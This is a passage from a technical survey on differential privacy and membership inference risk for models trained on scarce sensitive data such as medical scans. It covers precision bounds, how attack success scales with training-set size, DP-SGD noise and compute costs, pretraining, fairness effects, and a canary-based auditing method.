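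The last column below shows how large a pool an owner would need to train on about 1,000 records and keep precision at or below 10%.

| Epsilon | Precision limit, *p* = 50% | Precision limit, *p* = 1% | Pool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 68,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 490,000 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 27 million |

The published version, *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference: Less Can Be More* (2024), shows that an owner who trains on less of the pool can use a larger epsilon and keep the same limit on precision. The gain from weaker noise can outweigh the loss of data. Going from half the pool to a tenth allows epsilon to rise by 2.2. Thudi and colleagues tested this by fixing the limit at its value for training on half the pool with an epsilon of 1, 2 or 3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy tended to peak when they trained on 30% of the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten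 digits, half was often best. They also ran LiRA against their models and found that the sampling rate affected its precision more than epsilon did.

Part of this effect is that a smaller sample contains fewer members to find. Sampling leaves the limit on the ratio of true to false positives at e^ε. Sampling protects someone in the training set only as long as the attacker cannot tell whether the owner picked them. In DP-SGD, δ is above zero, so an attack that answers "member" rarely enough can reach a precision close to 100%, even at ε = 1. The limit then applies only to attacks that flag the record with probability much greater than δ.

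Someone with little data can seldom use this result. A team with all 200 known cases of a rare disease has no larger pool to sample from. If it trains on all of them, *p* is 1 and the limit is 100%. If it trains on a random 100, it gives up half its data, and the limit is still 99.97% at an epsilon of 8. The smaller training set may also make each remaining record easier to detect.

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that real training sets are usually a small fraction of a larger population, especially in sensitive domains, so attackers cannot assume that half their candidates are members. This is a reasonable objection to experiments with balanced sets. The low proportion of members gives even a small dataset some protection against a stranger who tests people at random, but it does not protect a patient from a neighbour who saw them go into the clinic and so has reason to suspect they are in the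 data.

### Guarantees that average over records or outputs

*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* applies the Gaussian trade-off curve to an attacker who knows the data distribution but does not know the training set and cannot plant records in it. Against this attacker, training gives some protection even without added noise, because the other records in a batch partly hide the target's gradient. For one step of ordinary training with a large batch, μ is roughly √(*K*/*n*), where *n* is the batch size and *K* measures how unusual the target's gradient is. For a typical record, *K* is about the number of trained parameters.

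In one experiment, the researchers trained only the last layer of an image classifier, which has 650 parameters. A batch of 650 examples gives a μ of about 1 per step. A batch of 50 gives about 3.6, which is enough to detect 70% of the batch at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. People with little data often have to use small batches, so they lose much of this natural protection.

The most vulnerable record is even less protected, since quadrupling *K* doubles μ. Without a cap on *K*, some records could distort the average gradient enough for an attacker to detect their presence. The guarantee also averages the attack's error rates over records drawn from the distribution, so one badly exposed patient hardly affects it.

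Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, again assume that the owner uses a random half of a fixed pool. Their definition requires that no attack guess any record's membership correctly with probability above 1/2 + η, which implies that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 2η. This probability is averaged over the algorithm's outputs. Lowy and colleagues point out that a program could therefore occasionally publish someone's record outright, output nothing the rest of the time, and still qualify. Practical membership privacy excludes such a program because its inequality must hold for every output. Izzo and colleagues suggest their weaker guarantee for low-stakes uses such as recommender systems, where the data are less sensitive than patient records.

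### When the attacker knows the participants

Practical membership privacy weakens as the attacker identifies more people in the training set. Lowy and colleagues prove that when the data owner picks one record from a parent set of two, practical membership privacy is the same as DP, apart from a factor of two in delta. An attacker is in much the same position after identifying all but one member of a small cohort and narrowing the last member down to two candidates. A nurse at a clinic that treats 40 people with a disease might be able to do this from memory.

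An attacker can also learn more after the model is public. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) defends strong assumptions about the attacker because information the attacker lacks may later become widely available, making an earlier release unsafe. The limits from DP do not have this problem, because they already assume that the attacker has this information. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) is similarly cautious. It assumes that the attacker has everyone else's complete record and knows the target's attributes, and it varies only the attacker's starting belief about whether the target is present.

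A more basic difficulty with rare diseases is that belonging to the pool may itself be the secret. Izzo and colleagues state that their guarantee conceals only which members of the pool the owner used, and that an algorithm can satisfy it while leaking any amount about who is in the pool. Practical membership privacy likewise treats the parent set as known. If the pool is everyone a hospital has diagnosed with a disease, an attacker who knows the pool already knows the diagnoses.

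It is more realistic to assume a low starting chance of success when the attacker wants a record's contents rather than its membership. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) derive limits for membership, attribute and reconstruction attacks, including attacks on several people at once. These limits depend only on the privacy parameters and the attacker's success rate without the model. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a patient's identity number, a model trained with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of zero can raise that chance to at most about 0.3%, however small the dataset is. A weak guarantee can therefore protect such a secret well even when it does little to hide membership.

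### Correlated records

The proofs of the limits on belief and precision also assume that a person's presence is unrelated to which other records are in the data. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when this assumption fails. In its extreme case, all *n* records in a training set are identical, so a dataset with the target differs from one without it in every record. The factor e^ε then becomes e^(*n*ε), just as it does for a patient who contributes *n* images. With 100 records, even an epsilon of 0.1 allows a factor of e^10.

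Real data are less extreme, but the effect is still large. Humphries and colleagues trained neural networks to detect heart disease with data from four hospitals, each with between 123 and 303 patients. They used one hospital's patients as members and those from the other three as non-members. A simple loss-based attack did considerably better on this split than when they shuffled all the patients together before splitting them. In another test, they used a clustering algorithm to split criminal-justice records into members and non-members, and the attack was almost perfect at an epsilon of 10.

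Lowering epsilon does not solve this. Humphries and colleagues trained a model to predict income using only women's records and an epsilon of 0.01. The attack worked about as well against this model as against one trained without differential privacy on equal numbers of men and women.

In these experiments, the attack partly detects which group a record comes from. Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in DP, which limits the effect of a single record. A model can reveal what a hospital's patients have in common even if the hospital leaves one of them out of the data. Izzo and colleagues consider some leakage of this kind unavoidable. An accurate model of blood pressure in people with a chronic disease will fit others with the disease better than people without it.

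The distinction matters less to a patient whose clinic trains on everyone it treats, because anyone who recognises her as one of its patients has also inferred that she is in the training set. Practical membership privacy allows correlated records in the parent set, but the owner must choose the training half at random, and a clinic that trains on all its patients does not do this.

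## How membership risk changes with the size of the training set

How much a weak guarantee helps depends on how exposed people would be without it. In image classifiers trained without DP, membership attacks succeed more often when there are few examples of each class. Adding data reduces the risk fairly quickly for the average record but much more slowly for the most vulnerable one.

Tobaben and colleagues cite earlier studies that found higher membership risk in models trained on fewer records and in classes with fewer examples. They measured how fast the risk falls as classes grow and proved that it falls at the same rate for a simplified classifier.

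### Why one example matters less in a larger class

The simplified classifier represents each image as a vector and stores one average per class, computed from *S* training examples. An image's score for a class is the inner product of the image and the class average, and it is higher when the two are more alike.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an image *x* was among the *S* examples. Including *x* pulls the average towards it, which changes its own score by about ⟨*x*, *x* − *m*⟩/*S*, where *m* is the true centre of the class. The score also depends on the other examples, which the attacker does not know. They make it vary with a standard deviation of √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*)/√*S*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the class. The attacker's success depends on the shift divided by this standard deviation:

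*r* = |⟨*x*, *x* − *m*⟩| / (√*S* · √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*)).

The shift shrinks as 1/*S*, while the variation that hides it shrinks only as 1/√*S*, so their ratio *r* shrinks as 1/√*S*. The best attack follows the Gaussian trade-off curve, with *r* in place of μ. The variation comes from other people's records rather than from noise added during training.

For a hypothetical record with *r* = 10/√*S*, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detects the record 13.8% of the time when its class has 25 examples, 1.8% of the time with 100 examples, and 0.14% of the time with 10,000.

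Once *r* is small, the attack's advantage (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate) is proportional to *r*. This gives a power law:

log(TPR − FPR) ≈ constant − ½ · log *S*.

At this rate, using four times as many examples per class halves the advantage, and using ten times as many reduces it about 3.2-fold. The constant is larger for records far from the centre of their class, but the proof shows that the advantage declines at the same rate for every fixed record.

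### Detection rates in fine-tuned classifiers

Tobaben and colleagues tested this on real classifiers. They started with a vision transformer, a type of neural network, already trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. They then trained only a new final layer on each of six smaller datasets, which is a common way to build a classifier from limited data. Only the records in these smaller datasets were at risk in the experiment. For each setting, they trained 257 models and attacked each with LiRA, using the other 256 as shadow models. The table gives the median true-positive rate over six repeats, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

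| Dataset | Classes | Smallest training set | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Camelyon (tissue samples) | 2 | 3.2% with 256 per class | 0.2% with 65,536 per class |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10 | 46% with 8 per class | 1.3% with 2,048 per class |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 41% with 8 per class | 3.7% with 512 per class |
| Pets (cats and dogs) | 37 | 16% with 8 per class | 15% with 32 per class |
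| Resisc45 (aerial scenes) | 45 | 27% with 32 per class | 7.2% with 256 per class |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 32% with 16 per class | 11% with 128 per class |

The Pets results are irregular, peaking at 26% with 16 examples per class, but the other datasets show a clear decline. The attack worked even on an accurate model. With eight examples per class, the CIFAR-10 model classified 92.7% of test images correctly, but the attack still identified almost half of its training images.

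Across all the datasets, the fitted slope of log advantage against log *S* was −0.51 at a false-positive rate of 10%, close to the predicted −0.5, but −0.56 at 1% and −0.63 at 0.1%. The simplified model also gives a steeper decline at low false-positive rates while records are still easy to detect. In the hypothetical example above, going from 25 to 100 examples cut the advantage about eightfold instead of twofold. The equation fitted to the vision transformer predicted detection rates fairly well for another pretrained network, ResNet-50.

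The number of classes also matters, which the simplified model does not predict. With 32 examples per class, the detection rate on CIFAR-100 images rose from 3.5% with two classes to 21% with 64 classes. The total number of records can therefore be a poor guide to risk. The attack identified 1.5% of members for a tissue classifier trained on 2,048 images in two classes, and 32% for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 1,600 images in 100 classes. A hospital that sorts a few thousand scans into many rare diagnoses is closer to the second case, but its classes would differ in size, whereas these experiments used the same number of examples in every class.

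In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) ran eight attacks on similar models to check whether the pattern was specific to LiRA. Most of the attacks weakened as the number of examples per class grew, in line with the power law. LiRA was the strongest in most settings, and its lead was largest when data were scarcest. Whether training updated only the final layer, small added components or the whole pretrained network made little difference to the strongest attacks, so training fewer parameters is unlikely to lower a clinic's risk much.

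### The most vulnerable record

Tobaben and colleagues also computed a separate true-positive rate for each tissue image in Patch Camelyon. They used a false-positive rate of 10% because each image was absent from only about half of the 257 models, which is too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

They then ranked the images by how easily the attack detected them. At three high quantiles of this ranking, the slopes were −0.56, −0.57 and −0.48, all near the theoretical value. For the most vulnerable image, the slope was only −0.27. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the average advantage about 3.2-fold and the maximum about 1.9-fold. Halving the maximum would take about 13 times as much data, compared with four times for the average.

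With 16,384 examples per class, the attack detected the most vulnerable image in at least 77% of the models trained on it. With 65,536 per class, it did so in at least 49%. The average detection rate at that size was 10.5%, hardly better than the 10% from random guessing.

The slow decline is consistent with the proof, which follows one fixed record as data are added. The maximum is taken over a growing set of records, and a larger set is more likely to include an extreme outlier. Detection rates also cannot exceed 100%, so the maximum stays close to that limit until there is enough data to lower it. The slope steepened to −0.35 when Tobaben and colleagues fitted only sizes of at least 32,768 examples per class.

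Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out which records are most exposed in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from *p* features. Let *h* be the squared distance of a record's features from the average, scaled by how much the features vary. Let *e* be the difference between the record's outcome and the value that the true relationship predicts. With *n* training records, including the record lowers its expected loss by approximately

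2*e*²*h* / (*n* − *p*).

The most exposed records therefore combine unusual features with an outcome that the features do not explain, such as that of a patient with an unusual medical history who responded unexpectedly to a drug.

This gap shrinks as 1/*n*, faster than the power law, but the random variation in the loss shrinks too. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation implied by the same model gives about |*e*|√*h* / (σ√(*n* − *p*)), where σ is the typical size of *e*. An attacker's evidence therefore again falls as one over a square root. If one patient's features are twice as far from the average as another's, and *e* is four times as large, the ratio is eight times as high. The first patient then needs a training set with 64 times as many records beyond the first *p* to be as well protected as the second.

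Deleting the outliers does not reliably remove the risk. Dorseuil and colleagues cite earlier work on the "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most vulnerable records often makes others vulnerable.

### How much data would match a formal guarantee

Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how large a dataset must be for LiRA to do no better than a given epsilon allows. They took the generic limit on the true-positive rate from epsilon and delta, with delta at 10⁻⁵, and solved their fitted equations for *S*. The table gives the number of examples needed in each of two classes.

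| Epsilon | Average record, FPR 10% | Average record, FPR 1% | Average record, FPR 0.1% | Most vulnerable record, FPR 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

An epsilon of 1 allows a detection rate of at most 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The average detection rate falls to that limit at about 19,000 examples per class. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the limit is 27%, and the detection rate for the most vulnerable record would fall to it at about 7 million examples per class.

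The figure of 7 million is very uncertain because it is more than a hundred times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment. If the steeper slope of −0.35 continued instead, roughly a million examples per class would be enough. Anyone with limited data would have too few examples in either case.

Tobaben and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with models actually trained with DP at the same epsilon, which would be far less vulnerable. A classifier trained on 19,000 examples per class only matches the highest average detection rate that an epsilon of 1 would permit, and only against one attack, so it does not itself have an epsilon of 1. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 1 would also limit the true-positive rate for every record to about 16% at a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 27% under the general bound.

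With Gaussian noise, a weak guarantee such as an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ limits the true-positive rate to 65% at a false-positive rate of 10%. This limit does little to show that DP would protect the average tissue image, since LiRA detected only 27% of members even with 256 examples per class and no DP. But LiRA detected the most vulnerable image at least 77% of the time with 16,384 examples per class, and the fitted trend implies a higher rate for smaller datasets. An epsilon of 8 would therefore guarantee that image a modest reduction in risk.

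### Models trained from scratch

The power law is less reliable when a model is trained from scratch on the sensitive data. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way on about 2,500 images per class, and their attack identified 8.4% of its members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the fine-tuned classifier, with 2,048 images per class, the figure was 1.3%. Part of the difference may come from the attack, because Carlini and colleagues also queried their model with altered copies of each image. Tobaben and colleagues add that in a large network trained from scratch, the shift caused by one record may never shrink to zero, in which case the power law would not hold. Their proof also assumes that examples follow a bell curve around the centre of their class, and they leave open what happens with heavy-tailed data, where extreme records are more common.

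Language models show a different pattern. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 on web text and attacked them with LiRA. They mostly report the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a model with 140 million parameters that saw each text once, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger training sets. A plausible reason for the lower AUC on small sets is that a single pass over 50,000 texts changes such a model too little for any one text to have a clear effect.

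People with little data rarely stop after one pass, however. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.620 for the full dataset and 0.744 for the half. Over ten passes, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797, although the later passes sometimes made the attack less successful at very low false-positive rates. Larger models were also easier to attack when trained on the same amount of data. A small team that trains a large model for many passes may therefore face more risk than the one-pass results suggest.

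Hayes and colleagues also found that whether an attack identifies a particular text depends heavily on chance. They trained 127 copies of a model on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random order of the data. The AUC hardly varied between copies, but the attack's decisions about individual texts often did. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on about 18% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct guess about such a text is not reliable evidence of membership.

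Decisions this unstable can still expose the people whose records were used in training. Only about 0.03% of non-members had them, so the attack seldom flags a text half the time unless the model trained on it. A patient whose record was flagged this often would have about an even chance of exposure each time a hospital released a newly trained model.

### When the attacker knows the other records

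More data protects a record only because the attacker is unsure about the rest of the training set. The inverse Hessian attack, one of eight that Bai and colleagues tested, assumes the attacker has the model's parameters and every training record except the target. Its success did not fall steadily as the dataset grew. On Patch Camelyon, it became considerably stronger with many examples per class and outperformed LiRA.

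In the simplified classifier, an attacker who knows the other examples in a class can calculate the class average with and without the target, then check which one the model uses. The target still shifts the average by only about 1/*S*, but no variation from the other examples hides the shift, so the target is as exposed in a class of a million examples as in a class of ten.

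## What a smaller epsilon costs when data or compute are short

The noise that DP requires reduces accuracy most when there are few records to average it over. Accepting a larger epsilon is often the easiest remedy because it requires no new patients or extra computing. If similar data exist, starting from a model pretrained on them can recover much of the same accuracy at a small epsilon.

### Noise in a simple average

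Suppose a clinic wants to publish the average of a symptom score that runs from 0 to 1, and the number of patients, *n*, is public. Adding or removing one patient changes the sum of the scores by at most 1, so adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/μ to the sum gives μ-Gaussian DP. Dividing the noisy sum by *n* gives an average whose noise has standard deviation 1/(*n*μ).

With 100 patients, that noise is 0.037 at an epsilon of 1 (μ = 0.27) and 0.006 at an epsilon of 8 (μ = 1.67). The clinic would need about 620 patients to reach 0.006 at an epsilon of 1, so loosening epsilon from 1 to 8 reduces the noise as much as having six times the data would.

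How much privacy noise matters depends on the sampling error, which comes from chance in which patients came to the clinic. If scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.3, the sampling error for 100 patients is 0.03. Privacy noise then raises the total error by 59% at an epsilon of 1, but by only 2% at an epsilon of 8. With 10,000 patients, even an epsilon of 1 adds less than 1%. Privacy noise shrinks as 1/*n* and sampling error only as 1/√*n*, so a strong guarantee adds little to the total error when the dataset is large.

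A neural network needs far more than one number. If each record contributes a list of *d* numbers with total length at most 1, the noise has a length of about √*d*/(*n*μ). For a million parameters and 100 patients, the noise length is about 6 at an epsilon of 8 and about 2 at an epsilon of 30, while the true average has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise points in random directions and partly cancels over many steps, but noise this large explains why people with little data are tempted to raise epsilon well past 8.

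### The same arithmetic in DP-SGD

If every batch of DP-SGD contains all *n* records, the noise on the average gradient at each step is *C*√*T*/(*n*μ), where *T* is the number of steps and *C* is the clipping limit. This is the clinic's formula multiplied by √*T*.

Most training uses smaller batches. Sampling them at random provides some privacy without noise, but less for a small dataset, because each batch is a larger share of it. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers on five sets of chest radiographs with batches of about 128 images. For an epsilon of 1, they needed a noise multiplier σ of 2.91 on the smallest set, with 12,000 training images, and 1.06 on the largest, with 137,902. They could use a similar σ on the smallest set, 1.07, only by allowing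 an epsilon of 6. Even then, training reached that limit after about 8,000 steps, compared with about 39,000 for the largest set at an epsilon of 1. Raising epsilon from 1 to 9 cut the noise 3.2-fold on the smallest set and 1.9-fold on the largest.

Larger batches help, up to a point. When σ is well above 1 and the number of steps is fixed, doubling the batch size requires doubling σ to keep the same epsilon, so the noise on the average gradient doesn't change. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela prove in *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) that the effective privacy noise stops depending on batch size in the limit of many steps, though a larger batch still reduces the variation from sampling. With small batches, σ can't be lowered in proportion to batch size at the same epsilon, because epsilon climbs steeply once σ falls below 1.

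Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, trains a model for 10,000 steps, and can tolerate noise equal to 2% of the clipping limit in each coordinate of the average gradient. The table gives the epsilon it can reach with δ at 10⁻⁵, computed with Rényi accounting, a standard way of adding up privacy loss over steps.

| Batch size | σ | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 3.1 |
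| 25 | 0.5 | 12 |

A hospital whose computers limit it to batches of 25 therefore gets a weak guarantee for the same amount of noise. A hospital with only 1,000 scans gets a weaker one still, because the same noise and number of steps give an epsilon of about 33 even if every batch contains every scan. It could bring epsilon back down to 2 by stopping after 100 steps, but the model might then be undertrained.

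Practitioners often fix the number of passes through the data instead of the number of steps. A larger batch then means fewer steps, and the privacy noise on each average gradient falls as one over the square root of the batch size. This noise is usually a larger problem than sampling error. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) puts it at 37 to 103 times the upper limit on the sampling error in image experiments with 50,000 records and about 2 million parameters, and at 26 to 192 times in language experiments.

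### The price in computing

DP-SGD takes more time and memory than ordinary training because it has to clip each record's gradient separately instead of computing one combined gradient for the whole batch. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*. With Opacus, a widely used library for private training, a graphics processor could hold 35 images at once for a mid-sized vision transformer, down from 268 without private training. Training processed images 2.6 to 3.2 times more slowly for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times more slowly for an older type of network.

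Much of this overhead is avoidable. Newer methods compute each gradient's length without storing the gradient, which roughly halves the compute needed. An implementation in the JAX framework was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training. Time, not memory, limits the batch size, since a program can process a large batch in pieces and add the noise once at the end. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues used batches of 25,000 on hardware that held fewer than 300 images at a time. They also warn against a common shortcut, in which software shuffles the data into fixed batches but calculates epsilon as if it had sampled every record independently. The true guarantee can then be significantly weaker than the reported one.

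In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels, and used the results to predict how best to train with a given amount of data, computing and privacy. More data or a larger epsilon soon stopped helping if computing was fixed, as did more computing if data and epsilon were fixed. For 100 million people's data and an epsilon of 1, they found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which is enough for a model of 114 million parameters. To train a billion-parameter model well, they suggest data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

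In their experiments, the best ratio of training text to model size at an epsilon of 1,000 looked closer to the best ratio at an epsilon of 1 than to the best ratio without privacy, so even a nominal guarantee constrains training. The settings that work best without privacy, a large model with small batches, gave very poor private models at most values of epsilon. Well-chosen settings gave similar results with 5 to 100 times less computing. A smaller model and bigger batches may therefore provide some of the accuracy that people get by raising epsilon.

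*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with a strong guarantee, an epsilon of 2. Training used 2,048 specialised chips and ran for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. The model performs roughly like non-private models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for a non-private Google model of similar size.

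Choosing training settings using private data also adds to the privacy loss. If a team compares learning rates by training ten models on the same patients, each with an epsilon of 8, and publishes them all, μ grows by a factor of √10 and the combined epsilon is about 36. To keep the total at 8, each run could have an epsilon of only about 2.1. Publishing just the best model can reveal less, but the choice still depends on private data, so the other nine runs add some privacy loss.

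Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one can save compute. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show that the usual rules for transferring settings fail under DP, because the noise overwhelms the gradient more in wider networks. Their replacement keeps the ratio of noise to gradient the same in both models. Tuning the small model on patient records would still use up some of the privacy budget.

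### Pretraining in place of private data

A model that already recognises most of the relevant features has less to learn from the private records. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested how much this helps with chest radiographs. The task was to detect a partly collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, or the absence of all four. The main experiment had 125 runs, one for each combination of five datasets from four countries, five starting points, and five privacy settings (budgets of 1, 3, 6 and 9, and no privacy). It took 1,616 hours of processor time, and each pass through the data took 2.08 to 2.16 times as long with privacy as without.

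Training started from one of five sets of weights. One set was random. Two were pretrained on everyday pictures, one on ImageNet with labels and the other, DINOv3, on about 1.7 billion web images without labels. The last two were pretrained on 153,255 labelled radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, an American hospital dataset, one without differential privacy and one with an epsilon of 7.93. The table lists the AUC, as a percentage, on the dataset with 12,000 training images.

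| Starting point | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 3 | ε ≤ 6 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.2 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet | 59.4 | 69.7 | 75.2 | 76.4 | 88.5 |
| DINOv3 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 90.2 |
| Radiographs | 90.5 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Radiographs, private | 85.4 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 87.2 |

The ImageNet row shows why people with little data might accept a weak guarantee. Raising the privacy budget from 1 to 9 gained 17 points on this small dataset, but only 2 to 6 points on the four larger ones. The same change gained only 0.7 points for the model pretrained on radiographs, so a hospital that had such a model would have almost no reason to give up the stronger guarantee. The randomly initialized model scored near 50, the score for guessing, even without privacy, so the noise did not cause its low score.

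Pretraining on radiographs without privacy performed best in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset and privacy setting, and tied with DINOv3 in the other. Averaged over the five datasets, its performance was 5.1 points lower with a privacy budget of 1 than with no privacy. The drop was 12.5 points for DINOv3 and 17.8 for ImageNet.

Training fewer parameters also helped. In a follow-up on two of the datasets, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues froze the network and trained only small added components, which cut the trained parameters from 49.5 million to about 2.2 million. This method beat full training in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 16.3 points. On the smallest dataset, it raised the radiograph-pretrained model to 92.5 at a budget of 1.

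These results probably overstate the benefit of pretraining on radiographs somewhat. The model pretrained on radiographs had already learned to detect the same five findings, so it began as a working classifier, an advantage a hospital with a new diagnosis would not have. It also used half the learning rate of the others under privacy, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the pretraining. The batches of 128 were far smaller than private training usually needs, which may have hurt the models with generic starting points most. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four datasets with a privacy budget of 1 and tested on the fifth, which came mostly from intensive care, pretraining on ImageNet scored slightly higher than pretraining on radiographs (67.4 against 66.2).

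Starting from a good pretrained model may also make repeated noisy steps unnecessary. In *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*, Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) approximate the loss near the pretrained parameters with a quadratic and draw the final model from a Gaussian distribution in a single step. But the privacy guarantee needs a limit on how much any possible record could change the quadratic. They propose estimating part of this limit from the training data, which may not include the most extreme record.

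### When the pretraining data are sensitive too

The epsilon of a fine-tuned model usually covers only the fine-tuning records. The best starting point in the table gives no formal protection to the patients whose radiographs are in MIMIC-CXR. *VaultGemma* raises the same objection about language models. Private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorised earlier, so calling the result private can create a false sense of security, particularly if anyone can download the model.

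Pretraining with DP answers this objection, but the privately pretrained radiograph model scored about 5 points lower than the non-private one at every budget. It still beat ImageNet in all 20 private combinations and DINOv3 in 18. However, its epsilon of 7.93 is itself practically a weak guarantee, and it covers single radiographs rather than whole patients. The fine-tuning hospital can give its patients an epsilon of 1 partly because the radiographs used for pretraining were protected only at 7.93.

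This tradeoff is easier to defend because the pretraining set was nearly 13 times as large as the smallest fine-tuning set. But a larger dataset protects the most vulnerable record much less than it protects the average one.

### Who loses accuracy

The noise added for privacy affects a subgroup's average more when the subgroup is small. If 20 of a clinic's patients have a rare diagnosis, the noise on their average score is 0.19 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.03 at an epsilon of 8, however many other patients the clinic has. Classifiers have a similar problem learning a rare class, and clipping makes it worse by shrinking the large gradients that unfamiliar cases tend to produce.

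The medical evidence shows a milder effect than this suggests. In the 2026 experiments, an epsilon of 1 lowered the score of the worst-off age or sex group by 17.7 points with ImageNet, about the same as the average loss. With DINOv3, the worst-off group lost 15.6 points against an average of 12.5. That group was usually patients aged 70 or over. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) compared eight findings, using about 153,500 training radiographs. At an epsilon of 7.89, the losses ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 points and had almost no correlation with how common a finding was (0.06). Findings that were hard to detect without privacy tended to lose more. However, even the least common finding had 2,602 positive images in the test set, so the comparison is weak evidence about diagnoses with a few dozen cases.

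The 2024 paper also reports results for a pancreatic cancer model trained on only 975 scans, without pretraining. Its AUC was 99.7 without privacy, 99.3 at an epsilon of 8, 95.6 at 1.06 and 86.8 at 0.29. The drop at 8 was not statistically significant, but at 1.06 and below the model began to perform noticeably worse on some age groups than on others. This is perhaps the best case for a weak guarantee on scarce data, but the task was easy and delta was 0.001, about one over the number of scans. With Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 8 at that delta allows an attack to detect a record in about 16% of runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 7.8% at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

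Some loss is unavoidable for rare information, because a model that learns a fact found in only one record has revealed something about that record. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about recent AI products it could not have known. They then had it write articles on those products and checked each claim. On average, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, compared with 32.9% before any fine-tuning. The difference at 16 was not statistically significant. In a separate test, private models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data. The private models made false statements in place of facts they had failed to learn.

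## Attack experiments on models trained with a large epsilon

An epsilon in the thousands does not rule out any attack, but DP-SGD with such an epsilon can make even very exposed training records much harder to detect. The best evidence is a 2024 study on CIFAR-10 by Aerni and colleagues. Later experiments suggest that the protection comes partly from the noise and partly from changes to the model that make it fit its training data less closely. Most of the protection disappears when developers push accuracy high enough.

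### The most exposed image in CIFAR-10

Aerni and colleagues measured how exposed single images are without any defence, using 20,000 classifiers, each trained on a random half of 50,000 images. They kept 64 as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the rest, which gave them separate error rates for each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of an average model's training images. It detected the most vulnerable image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

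The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an aeroplane without wings. A model usually predicts the assigned label for such an image only if it has memorised it, so its confidence depends heavily on whether the image was in its training data. In hospital data, a similar case might be a scan filed under the wrong diagnosis. Vulnerability falls quickly down the ranking, and the detection rate across the 500 most vulnerable images was 63%.

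For testing defences, the same paper proposes a cheaper method, which needs 500 canaries and 64 models.

1. Pick 500 training images at random and turn them into canaries, for instance by giving each one a random wrong label. Keep the other 49,500 images in every training set.
2. Train 64 models, with each canary in the training data of exactly half of them.
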